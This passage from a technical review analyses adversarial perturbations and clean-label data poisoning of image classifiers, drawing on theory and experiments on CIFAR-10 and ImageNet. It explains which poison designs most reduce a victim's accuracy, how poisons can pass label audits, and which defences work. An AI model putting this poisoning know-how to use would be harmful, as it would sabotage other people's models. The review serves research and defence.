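The perturbation towards "cat" is thus a weighted sum of all the cat pictures minus a weighted sum of all the dog pictures, shrunk to length ε. Pictures at right angles cannot cancel out, so each one contributes to every perturbation. In this setting, the claim that the perturbation contains class features has an exact meaning, although the perturbation would still look like noise to a person.

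They then analysed mathematically a second network trained on the perturbed pictures with their target labels. Its decision is the sign of the sum of two terms with the same structure as in the linear case, one from the mislabelled pictures and one from the perturbations. The second term is the crafting model's own decision function multiplied by a positive number. For random targets, they prove that as the number of pictures and the number of pixels grow, the two networks give the same answer for z with probability at least 99.99%. The exceptions are inputs that strongly resemble a few training pictures without weakly resembling many others. A training picture is one example, because the second network may have learned the random label that came with it. The proof also assumes that the votes for z mostly add up instead of cancelling, so it covers pictures that the crafting model classifies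 by a wide margin.

For fixed targets, they find that the two terms grow at the same rate, as in the linear case. To explain how networks still learn from such data, they assume in an appendix that ordinary networks rely only on non-robust features. This assumption is a stronger version of the hypothesis that D_det was designed to test, so the appendix gives little independent support for that hypothesis.

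CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the right-angle condition. For 50,000 pictures, the cosine of the angle between any two would have to be below 1/150,000. Even random vectors with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine of about 1/55, and at most 3,072 such vectors can be exactly at right angles to one another. The perturbed pictures must meet the condition too, which limits the perturbation budget ε to roughly 0.04 for 50,000 pictures of length 14. The experiments used 0.5, more than ten times as much.

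### Perturbing noise instead of pictures

The mislabelled pictures are only a nuisance in this theory, so Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki also replaced them with random noise. They attacked each noise image towards a random target and labelled it with that target. Using noise also ensures that the second network isn't learning from real objects of the target class, since a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" might have a horse in the background. The theorem is stronger for noise images. The two networks agree on any given input with high probability, and the second can classify the whole original training set without having seen a picture from it. But the proof requires the number of pixel values in each image to exceed the square of the number of noise images, which would allow at most 55 noise images at the size of CIFAR-10's pictures.

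The experiments went well beyond that limit. In the main one, even the original data were random noise, made up of 1,000 vectors with 10,000 entries each and labels chosen by coin toss. The crafting model memorised these labels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki then made new noise vectors, perturbed them with an ℓ2 budget of 0.78, and trained a second network on them. Its accuracy on the original 1,000 vectors was 52% after training on one perturbed vector, 54% after 10, 65% after 100 and 99% after 10,000. A network trained on the same 10,000 noise vectors without perturbations scored 50%.

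The linear sum predicts these figures closely. Each original vector has a length of about 58 and contributes equally to w, so its component along u is about 58/√1,000, or 1.8. The perturbations therefore shift its score toward the correct side by about 0.78 × 1.8 × n. The new noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 33√n, because 33 is the typical inner product of two such vectors. The shift is about 0.043√n standard deviations of this noise, which implies accuracies of 52%, 55%, 67% and almost 100%. When the original set had 10,000 vectors instead of 1,000, measured accuracy fell from 99% to 80%, as expected if each vector has a smaller share in the perturbation.

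This shows that the mechanism works, in a setting where there is nothing to generalise. The labels were coin tosses, so the second network recovered facts that the first had memorised. For real classes, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which are much deeper than the network in the theorems. The random targets excluded the true class, so every label was wrong. The networks had these accuracies on clean test pictures:

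| Training data | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, random targets, ℓ2 budget | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Pictures, next class as target, ℓ2 budget | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Pictures, random targets, few pixels changed | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Noise, random targets, ℓ2 budget | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10, as in 2019, and 2.0 on the other two. In the third row, the attacker could change at most 10, 35 and 150 pixels respectively, each by any amount. These sparse changes were enough for CIFAR-10, but the network learned almost nothing about clothing from them, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki suggest that a few pixels may not override objects that fill most of the picture.

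The results for noise are harder to reconcile with the linear theory, under which networks should learn from perturbations added to noise at least as well as from those added to mislabelled photographs. Networks trained on the perturbed noise reached accuracies around 30% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but stayed at chance on CIFAR-10. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki attribute this to the difference between noise and natural images, and to the classifier's inability to extract features from noise that also work on photographs. If they are right, what a deep network learns from a perturbation depends on the image it is added to.

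### Wide networks and arbitrary pictures

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the right-angle condition. They also allowed any training time and any budget, and they call the budget in their first paper unrealistically tight. They replaced the special attack on the decision boundary with a single gradient step, a common form of attack. However, their result requires a very wide network. The number of hidden units must grow with at least the square of the number of pixel values, and that square is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 before any factor for training time.

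In so wide a network each weight barely changes during training, a situation that theorists call lazy training. Almost every hidden unit stays on the side of zero where its random starting weights put it, and the network behaves nearly linearly around its starting point. The perturbation for picture xₙ is then, for the simplest loss, parallel to

Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ

plus a remainder that becomes relatively smaller with more pixels and longer training. If the units output zero for negative sums, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a random hidden unit is active on both pictures. It is larger for similar pictures. The perturbation of one particular dog towards "cat" therefore draws more on the training pictures that resemble that dog, whereas in the linear case all pictures receive the same pattern.

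The theorem on matching decisions compares two voting formulas, one for each network:

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z)(xₙ·z)

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ)(xₖ·z)

Here rₙ is the nth perturbation, and the second network trains on the perturbations alone. The random targets have dropped out of ĝ, so each original picture contributes in favour of its true label. The two networks agree on z with high probability if f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign and both are far enough from zero. The threshold for ĝ includes the term √d/(ε√N), where d is the number of pixel values. For pictures of length √d, this term equals ‖x‖/(ε√N), the inverse of the ratio in the linear case. If the second network trains on whole perturbed pictures, the corresponding term also grows as z more closely resembles the training pictures, so the network needs more examples.

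The same-sign condition assumes much of the theorem's conclusion. It requires the approximate versions of the two networks to agree, and the theorem extends that agreement to the networks themselves. Kumano and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is easier to interpret, which is that the training pictures' votes on z should be largely consistent. The closer γ is to 1, the more linear the network is and the less consistency is needed. The theorem may guarantee nothing for an ambiguous picture that resembles both classes about equally.

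They tested the theorem mostly on simulated data, with two classes drawn from overlapping normal distributions. On this data, 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the proof requires, and agreement improved as the number of dimensions increased. On real images, they tested only two easy pairs of classes: the digits 1 and 2, and T-shirts and ankle boots.

### What fails for deep networks on photographs

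Networks such as ResNet-50 are deep and not especially wide, and their hidden layers change a great deal during training as they learn to detect textures and parts of objects. Lazy training excludes this kind of learning. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only low-level features, which are pixel-by-pixel sums of the training images, and that attacks on deep networks probably exploit higher-level ones. The proofs also assume two classes and idealised gradient descent, though these seem to be smaller obstacles than depth.

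*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) derives the best linear classifier for perturbed training data and calculates its accuracy on separate subgroups of clean test data. The perturbation adds bias terms to the equation for the classifier's weights, which depend on the perturbation's direction and size. This makes the theory of linear models more precise, but no closer to explaining deep networks.

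Experiments provide more direct evidence that linear calculations matter for deep networks. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a way to make pictures useless as training data by adding perturbations computed with only linear classifiers. Deep networks trained on the perturbed pictures fail to learn useful features. If part of the training set is left clean, the networks still learn from that part, because the weight updates from the perturbed pictures are almost at right angles to those from the clean ones.

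## What follows when the perturbed images keep their original labels

In D_det, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every dog picture towards "frog" and labelled it "frog". If someone changes those labels back to "dog", a person inspecting the training set would find nothing wrong with it. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) points out that a network trained on this set should do badly on clean pictures, and that this follows from the D_det result without any new experiment. The argument is a short addendum to Nakkiran's comment, which appeared in the journal Distill in August 2019 as part of a discussion of the work of Ilyas and colleagues.

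### Renaming the classes

Write x(y→y+1) for a picture of class y that an attack has pushed towards the next class in the list. The argument has three steps:

1. A network trained on the pairs (x(y→y+1), y+1) tends to answer y on clean pictures of class y. This is the D_det experiment.
2. Rename every class to the one before it in the list, both in the training labels and in the network's answers. The pictures and the training stay the same. The pairs are now (x(y→y+1), y), and wherever the network used to answer y, it now answers y−1.
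3. A network trained on the perturbed pictures with their true labels therefore tends to answer y−1 on clean pictures of class y.

Deer comes just before dog in CIFAR-10's list of classes, so the deer pictures in D_det are perturbed to contain non-robust cues for dogs and are labelled "dog". Renaming changes that label to "deer", which is what the pictures show. The new network still learns the dog cues, but it associates them with the label "deer". A clean photograph of a dog contains the same cues, so the network tends to classify it as a deer. It likewise tends to classify cats as birds.

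Nakkiran expects the attack to extend to any rearrangement of the labels, such as swapping cats and dogs. To make a network classify clean cat images as dogs, the poisoner would perturb the dog images towards "cat" and keep their "dog" labels.

### The two conditions

Renaming the classes is harmless for an ordinary classifier because its training doesn't depend on which class has which name. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the usual loss depends only on how the correct row's score compares with the others. If we reorder the labels and the rows in the same way, every picture has the same loss as before and the gradients differ only in the order of the rows, so the two networks stay identical throughout training except for that order. The rows start at random values from a single distribution, so every order is equally likely. On average, the renamed training set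 therefore gives the same results as the original, and single runs differ only as much as two runs with different random starts.

This symmetry would break if the loss function penalised some confusions more than others, or if training started from a last layer whose outputs already corresponded to particular classes. It would also break if engineers chose the training settings by accuracy on clean images with true labels, because the best settings for D_det need not be the best for the poison.

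The other condition is that a single renaming must make all the training labels true. Each class therefore needs a single target that no other class shares. If dogs and cats both had the target "frog", their pictures would carry the same label, and no renaming could separate them. The shift by one in D_det meets this condition, but D_rand doesn't, because its label "cat" covers dogs, trucks and everything else. The classes can differ in size, since renaming keeps every group of pictures together.

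### Clean accuracy of the implied poisons

The argument also lets us calculate the victim model's accuracy from published results. Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of D_det from CIFAR-10, one with an ordinary crafting model and one with an adversarially trained one. For each version, they reported the new network's accuracy on the true test labels and on those labels shifted up by one class. Renaming moves every answer down one class, so the accuracy on the shifted labels becomes the victim model's clean accuracy, and the accuracy on the true labels becomes the rate at which the victim model answers one class too low.

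Nakkiran's comment contains the same pair of figures for his own PGD attacks, which used 10 steps against a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The table applies the renaming to all four pairs. Its figures are calculated from published CIFAR-10 results, not measured on poisoned networks.

| Perturbations | Clean accuracy | One class too low | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary crafting model, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 16.2% | 43.7% | 40.1% |
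| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained crafting model, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 65.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary crafting model, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 40.4% | 23.7% | 35.9% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary crafting model, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 27.3% | 33.2% | 39.5% |

Nakkiran derives only the 43.7%, which is the rate at which the poisoned network makes one specific error, such as calling a dog a deer. The network makes other errors on 40.1% of the test pictures, so its clean accuracy is 16.2%, not the 56.3% left after subtracting only the first error.

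Without the shifted test set, the 43.7% would show only that clean accuracy can't exceed 56.3%. Some other D_det results give ceilings of this kind, 35.6% for Restricted ImageNet and 66.6% for the CIFAR-10 replication by Crawford and colleagues.

When the crafting model is adversarially trained, the victim does much better because it learns mainly from the shapes, which now match their labels. Its accuracy of 65.5% is still about 30 points below that of a network trained on unperturbed pictures. The predicted confusion accounts for little of this loss, since the victim picks the class before the true one 5.8% of the time and each of the other eight wrong classes 3.6% of the time on average. Fowl and colleagues later measured 81.79% clean accuracy in a direct test with an adversarially trained crafting model, although they used different networks and an ℓ∞ budget.

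The third row shows that an ordinary crafting model doesn't guarantee a strong poison. There the victim would be right more often than it would make the shifted error. In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues stressed that networks trained on D_det follow the non-robust cues more than the robust ones. This is true of their own perturbations, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment it was the other way round. He ran 10 PGD steps where they ran 100, which may be the reason, though the budgets and networks also differed. (A second kind of perturbation in his comment, designed to fool only the crafting model, implies a much weaker poison, with clean accuracies of 75.9% and 70.8%.)

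The victim's architecture should matter as well. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on D_det pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher clean accuracy were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary data. After renaming, these same architectures would make the shifted error more often. A poisoner who doesn't know the victim's network could therefore roughly estimate the damage by checking how often the perturbed pictures fool ordinarily trained networks of several designs.

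### An example with two features

All four implied poisons have correct labels, yet models trained on them have clean accuracies ranging from 16.2% to 65.5%. A small example shows how much accuracy depends on the relative strength of the cues.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A robust feature x₁ equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest, and the attacker can't change it. A brittle feature z is normally distributed with mean 0.05y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is five standard deviations from zero, so its sign almost always matches y. In every training example, the attacker leaves the label unchanged but shifts z by −0.1y, which moves its mean from 0.05y to −0.05y.

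Given enough examples, a linear classifier trained with the usual loss learns the log-odds, the logarithm of how much more probable y = +1 is than y = −1. The robust feature contributes x₁ · ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2x₁. A normally distributed feature with mean my and standard deviation s contributes 2mz/s². For z on clean data, this is 2 × 0.05/0.01² = 1,000 times z, and on the poisoned data m is −0.05, which reverses the sign. The learned scores are therefore:

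- after training on clean data, 2.2x₁ + 1,000z;
- after training on poisoned data, 2.2x₁ − 1,000z.

On poisoned examples the second classifier is almost always right, so a validation set taken from the same data would not reveal a problem. On a clean example with y = +1, z is about 0.05, and the score is about 2.2 − 50 even when the robust feature is correct. The classifier can be right only if z is below 0.0022, almost 4.8 standard deviations under its mean. Clean accuracy drops from nearly 100% to less than 0.0001%.

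If the standard deviation of z is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the attack still reverses the mean, so z is still useful but non-robust. But it is a weak predictor, because its sign is right on clean data only 69% of the time. The poisoned score is now 2.2x₁ − 10z. When x₁ is correct, 10yz has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier errs only if 10yz exceeds 2.2, which happens about 4.5% of the time. When x₁ is wrong, z almost never corrects the answer. Clean accuracy is therefore about 0.9 × 95.5%, or 86%, compared with 90% after training on clean data.

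The attacker reversed z completely in both cases, so brittleness alone doesn't make a strong poison. The brittle feature must also have more influence in training than the robust one. In this example, the two features have equal influence, on average when x₁ is correct, at a standard deviation of about 0.048. At that level, z alone would be about 85% accurate on clean data, and the poisoned classifier is about 45% accurate.

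The brittle features that make a poison strong may be weaker in clean photographs. Suppose the attacker shifts the weak z by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Its mean moves to −0.15y, three times as far from zero as in clean data, and the learned weight goes from −10 to −30. Clean accuracy then falls to 54%, although z is as weak a predictor on clean data as before. PGD can exaggerate cues in a similar way, because it keeps raising the crafting model's confidence in the target class after the model's prediction has changed.

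Photographs presumably contain many weak cues instead of one. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analysed such a case, with one robust feature of mean y and d brittle features of mean ηy, all independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An attacker who may shift each feature by 2η can reverse the mean of every brittle one. In this model, the best classifier for the poisoned data has a clean accuracy of

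Φ((1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²))),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Take σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the values that Tao and colleagues use for illustration. Each brittle feature then has the right sign only 50.4% of the time, and the robust feature alone gives an accuracy of 84%. With 10,000 brittle features the poisoned classifier's clean accuracy is 50%, and with 40,000 it is 9%, while training on clean data would give 92% and 99%. Many tiny cues can thus have the same effect as one strong brittle feature.

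Tao and colleagues also prove that an attacker can do harm in this model by shifting the brittle features towards the correct label, which makes the classifier rely on them more than clean data would justify. The damage is always smaller than when the attacker shifts them against the label.

### Random targets under the original labels

If the poisoner draws the targets at random, as in D_rand, and keeps the original labels, the renaming argument no longer applies. The cues for "cat" appear about equally often under all ten labels, so they don't help predict the label, while the dog's muzzle still predicts "dog" perfectly. Training should therefore lead the network to learn the shapes rather than associate the cat cues with a particular wrong label.

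In the two-feature example, random targets put z near +0.05 in half the examples of each class and near −0.05 in the other half, provided the attacker leaves z unchanged when the target is the true label. The classifier therefore gives z no weight and has a clean accuracy of 90%. If z has a standard deviation of 0.01 around each value, this is almost ten points lower than after training on clean data, but the classifier makes no systematic error.

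This reasoning requires that the random draw can return the true class, as it could in D_rand. Otherwise, pictures with cat cues have every label except "cat", and the cues become evidence against the class they come from. With only two classes, excluding the true one leaves a single possible target, so the random poison is identical to the fixed one. With ten classes, a clean cat picture would combine a shape that indicates "cat" with cues that never occurred under that label in training, and we can't tell from the renaming argument which of the two would determine the network's prediction.

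*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) also uses a consistent link between perturbation and label to explain why class-wise poisons work. These poisons add the same perturbation to every picture of a class. Because the perturbation correlates with the true label, networks seem to learn it rather than the picture's content. The perturbations in D_det differ from picture to picture, but those within a class all share a target, so the cues they contain still correlate with the label.

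Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, compared random and fixed targets on CIFAR-10 pictures that kept their original labels. They made the perturbations with 200 steps of PGD against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, under an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, and chose the target in five ways:

- a class drawn at random;
- the class that the crafting model considered least likely for that picture;
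- the wrong class that it considered most likely;
- the next class in the list;
- the other member of a fixed pair of neighbouring classes, so that the two swap places.

Wang and colleagues then trained victim models adversarially and measured their accuracy under attack, which is about 50% after adversarial training on clean pictures. The first three rules failed to poison the victims. The last two reduced this accuracy to 30–35%. They attribute the difference to consistency, since only these two rules give all pictures of a class the same target and different classes different targets.

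The results fit the renaming argument, and the success of the swap supports Nakkiran's expectation that the attack isn't limited to shifting the list by one. But the test is indirect, because Wang and colleagues adversarially trained both the crafting model and the victims, so the cues that mattered were mostly robust ones. They also used a budget four times the usual 8/255. We therefore still don't know how an ordinarily trained victim would respond to random targets.

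### Comparison with flipped labels

The renaming argument also applies to label flipping. If every label in the unperturbed CIFAR-10 training set is moved down by one, so that each dog is labelled "deer", a network trained on this set should answer one class too low on 95.3% of clean test pictures, because renaming turns each correct answer into that error. The rate for the poison is 43.7%. Flipping is more effective because it attaches every feature to the wrong label, while the shapes in the poisoned images still support the right answer.

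*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) points out that mislabelled examples are no use to an attacker when human reviewers audit the training set and label each example by how it looks.

Reviewers who replaced every label in the flipped set, D_det, with the true one would turn a training set that gives 43.7% clean accuracy into one that should give 16.2%. Tao and colleagues point out that perturbed examples remain just as harmful when experts have labelled them correctly. They add that detecting and discarding the perturbed images doesn't solve the problem either, because if the poisoner has perturbed the whole training set, the victim has nothing left to train on.

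## Experiments with perturbed images under their original labels

Nakkiran only outlined the poison in 2019. Two groups made it and trained networks on it in 2021, Tao and colleagues in February and Fowl and colleagues in June. In the study by Fowl and colleagues, the larger of the two, the poison reduced a network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

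### The two-level problem and its replacement

The poisoner would ideally choose the perturbations δ that maximise E[L(θ(δ), x, y)], the victim's loss on clean examples. This problem has two levels, because θ(δ) comes from a problem of its own, the victim's training run, which minimises Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over θ on the poisoned pictures xᵢ + δᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. Fowl and colleagues replace θ(δ) with θ*, the fixed parameters of the crafting model. The untargeted version of their poison then solves

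maximise Σ L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

which is an ordinary adversarial attack on each picture separately. For the class-targeted version they choose a rule g that gives every class a different wrong class as its target, and solve

minimise Σ L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ)).

On CIFAR-10, g moves each class three places along the class list. The attack pushes images of cats towards "frog", frogs towards "truck" and aeroplanes towards "cat", but every image keeps its true label.

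Perturbations that solve this easier problem are not mathematically guaranteed to solve the original one. The attack maximises the loss of a model that the victim never uses, so the case for the replacement rests on the renaming argument and on experiments. The replacement is much faster to solve. Tao and colleagues' own version took 38.5 minutes on CIFAR-10, including training the crafting model. An earlier method, which trains a separate network to produce the perturbations and tackles both levels of the original problem, took them 7,412 minutes, or about five days. The two poisons were about equally strong, with models trained on them reaching clean accuracies of 15.70% and 15.76%.

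For their main experiments, Fowl and colleagues crafted the perturbations on a ResNet-18, using 250 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also applied random data augmentation during the attack. Engineers routinely augment training images with small changes such as cropping and mirroring, and a perturbation that works only on the exact original might not survive them. The victim models started from random parameters and trained for 100 passes through the poisoned set.

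### Clean accuracy after training on the poison

The poisoner isn't supposed to know the victim's architecture, so Fowl and colleagues tested the same poisons on five:

| Training set | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 94.56% | 92.24% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 52.97% | 41.06% | 42.91% | 33.99% |
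| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 28.49% | 23.05% | 20.90% | 20.53% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 7.03% | 7.08% | 6.22% | 7.15% |

The size of the perturbation explains very little of the damage. A ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise reached a clean accuracy of 90.52%, while one trained on images perturbed within the same budget by the one-step fast gradient sign method reached only 76.35%.

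More PGD steps make a stronger poison. For the untargeted attack on a ResNet-18 victim, clean accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. This may explain why Nakkiran's perturbations, made with only 10 steps at the same budget, seemed to make a much weaker poison.

The choice of crafting model matters less, as long as it was trained normally. With four other architectures as crafting models, a ResNet-18 victim scored between 9.71% and 18.53%. With an adversarially trained crafting model, the five victims scored between 77.70% and 85.58%, which is 7 to 15 points below training on clean pictures. The budget was still 8/255, so smaller perturbations can't explain why the poisoning was weaker. The result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an adversarially trained model relies little on the features that PGD could attach to a wrong label.

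Earlier poisons did less damage to a ResNet-18 at the same budget. The best of them, unlearnable examples, left it with a clean accuracy of 19.85%. These perturbations lower the loss on the true label, so the victim model has little left to learn from the image itself.

On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, the class-targeted attack reduced accuracy far more than the untargeted one. A ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean data, 36.63% with the untargeted poison, and 1.45% with the class-targeted poison. With half the budget, the class-targeted poison still reduced accuracy to 3.57%. All of these figures are above the 0.1% expected by chance, so the victim did learn a little of what the pictures show.

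Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack is weaker because it tends to push pictures into a few classes. If hens, trucks and violins all receive cues for "ostrich", those cues don't help the victim model predict any label, and it can learn without them. Giving each class its own fixed target makes the cues predictive. Wang and colleagues compared random and fixed targets and also found that the targets need to be consistent.

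The same weakness makes the 6.25% less reliable. An untargeted attack starts from a random point, which influences the class each picture ends up in, and some of the resulting poisons are much weaker than others. Fowl and colleagues disclose in an appendix that their untargeted figures come from one of their better poisoned sets. The class-targeted 7.25% is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on such a selection, and the results for the other four architectures are within about a percentage point of it.

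### What the victim models learned

The victims learned their training data, so a failure to train doesn't explain their low clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals, about the same as its accuracy on the test set. Every original lies within 8/255 of an image that the model almost always classifies correctly, so the unaltered photographs are adversarial examples for this model.

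The errors also fit the renaming argument. For the class-targeted poison, Fowl and colleagues compared how the crafting model classified the poisoned images with how the victim misclassified clean test images. The victim confused the same pairs of classes in the opposite direction. For example, the attack added frog cues to cat images that kept the label "cat", and the victim classified clean frogs as cats. This is stronger evidence than the low accuracy, because we would not expect these particular errors from a model that had merely learned nothing useful.

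Fowl and colleagues then kept the pictures from the untargeted poison but replaced each true label with the class that the crafting model assigned to the perturbed picture. A new ResNet-18 trained on this set reached a clean accuracy of 78.98%. It reached 75.69% with soft labels, which give the crafting model's probability for every class. The same pictures had produced 6.25% under their true labels, so they contain much that helps a model classify clean photographs (a control with photographs of house numbers scored far lower). Fowl and colleagues describe the relabelled result as almost as good as clean training, but this overstates it, since the gap is more than 15 points. The result is still well above the 63.3% of Ilyas and colleagues, probably because the budget was larger and the attack ran for more steps.

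A victim can't repair the data this way in practice. The new labels come from the crafting model, and the victim could train such a model only with the clean data that the poisoner is withholding.

A network trained on the relabelled set without cats still learned to recognise cats. Because the labels were shifted by three places, the pictures labelled "cat" in that set were perturbed aeroplanes. An aeroplane's shape does not help a network recognise cats, so the network probably learned about cats from the perturbations.

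### Poisons without features from another class

Tao and colleagues call perturbed training pictures with correct labels "delusive". They tested five kinds, all inspired by the 2019 experiments. The first, P1, repeats the construction of D_det but keeps the true label. The others vary either the direction of the perturbation or whether all pictures of a class share it. The table gives the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of ResNet-18 models trained on these pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, after ordinary and after adversarial training.

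| Poison | Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| P1 | towards a fixed wrong class, separate for each picture | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| P2 | towards the true class, separate for each picture | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| P3 | towards a fixed wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| P4 | towards the true class, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
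| P5 | random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. P1 confirms the poisoning result independently of Fowl and colleagues. P1 is also far more harmful than P2, as Tao and colleagues proved for their model with one robust and many brittle features.

P5 makes all these accuracies harder to interpret. Its patterns are random noise made without any classifier, so they contain nothing about cats or frogs. Yet a network trained on pictures with these patterns does no better than guessing on clean test pictures. As with other class-wise poisons, the network seems to learn the pattern instead of the picture's content, and clean pictures don't have the pattern. So a drop to chance level isn't evidence that a perturbation contains features of another class.

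The other findings of Fowl and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Random patterns should not make a network classify frogs as cats or score reliably below 10%, and relabelling the randomly perturbed pictures would not teach a network to recognise clean objects. The random poison also failed against a DenseNet-121, although the adversarial poison worked as well on that architecture as on the others. Tao and colleagues suggest that the DenseNet-121 is less prone to learning simple patterns at the expense of everything else.

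The perturbations also disrupted training on a task that needs no human labels. In this task, a network learns to predict how far a picture has been rotated, and what it learns is then reused for another task. The poison therefore doesn't depend on labels that people have assigned.

### Mixtures of clean and poisoned pictures

The experiments so far assume that the poisoner has altered every training picture. Someone who scrapes photographs from the web may also have clean ones from elsewhere. Fowl and colleagues therefore varied the clean share of the training set, and compared each mixture with training on its clean part alone:

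| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures are clean, clean accuracy is 85.34%, compared with about 7% when all are poisoned. Adding the 45,000 poisoned pictures even raises accuracy by three points over training on the clean ones alone. This benefit almost disappears when 20% of the pictures are clean, and at 50% and 80% the poisoned pictures do slight harm. Fowl and colleagues conclude that the victim might as well have thrown the poisoned pictures away. This is close to success for a company that wants to make its own photographs useless to others, but a failure for an attacker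 who wants to ruin a model also trained on other data.

The earlier example with two features shows why a small share of clean examples has such a large effect. The robust feature is right in 90% of cases and has a weight of 2.2. When every training example is poisoned, the reversed brittle feature z has a weight of about 50 in the misleading direction. If a share c of the examples is clean, z points towards the label in those examples, so a well-fitted classifier can give z a weight of at most ln((1 − c)/c) against the class it naturally belongs to. For c = 20% that is 1.4, which is less than the robust feature's weight, so clean accuracy returns from almost nothing to 90%. In this example, the poison stops working as soon as the clean share exceeds the robust feature's error rate. Shapes in photographs are quite reliable, so a few per cent of clean pictures might be enough to make a network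 rely on shape instead.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, repeated the test with a much larger ℓ∞ budget of 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images carrying the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues. Its accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 8.2% with every image poisoned, 87.2% with a fifth of them clean, and 91.9% with 60% clean. The budgets differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2021 results, but the pattern is the same, and other poisons show it too. With a fifth of the data clean, accuracy was between 86.4% and 93.8% for all seven existing methods they compared.

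Yu and Sakuma suggest that this happens because, once the training set includes clean pictures, the victim's training directly lowers the loss on clean data, which the poisoner is trying to raise. Their own attack avoids this conflict. They first train a deliberately bad model on a mix of clean and mislabelled pictures, then adjust the perturbations so that a model trained on clean and poisoned pictures ends up with similar parameters. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack reduced clean accuracy to 60.2%, but it needed a perturbation budget of 25/255. At 8/255, the victim still reached 90.9%.

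Clean images help a model recognise a class only if they show that class. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people and left unchanged those of the other 10,525 people in the training set. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%, although almost all the training data was clean.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Fowl and colleagues tried seven defences against the class-targeted poison. Adversarial training restored a ResNet-18's accuracy to 83.01%, while the other six defences reached at most 24.61%. Those six included smoothing the images, adding fresh random noise, blending pairs of images and adding noise to the training gradients.

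The non-robust features account predicts this recovery. Because adversarial training recomputes the perturbations at every step, it can reverse any cue that fits within the perturbation budget, so a frog cue in a cat picture at one step may be gone at the next. The network can reliably lower its loss only by using features that survive these changes. The cat's visible shape survives, and in a poisoned set it still matches the label.

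An adversarially trained victim should also do about as well on the poison as on clean data, since it makes little use of non-robust features in either case. The results of Tao and colleagues closely match this prediction. Adversarial training gave 84.18% accuracy on P1 and 85.18% on clean images. Ordinary training on clean images gave 94.62%, so most of the remaining gap comes from the usual loss of accuracy under adversarial training, and the poison accounts for about one point.

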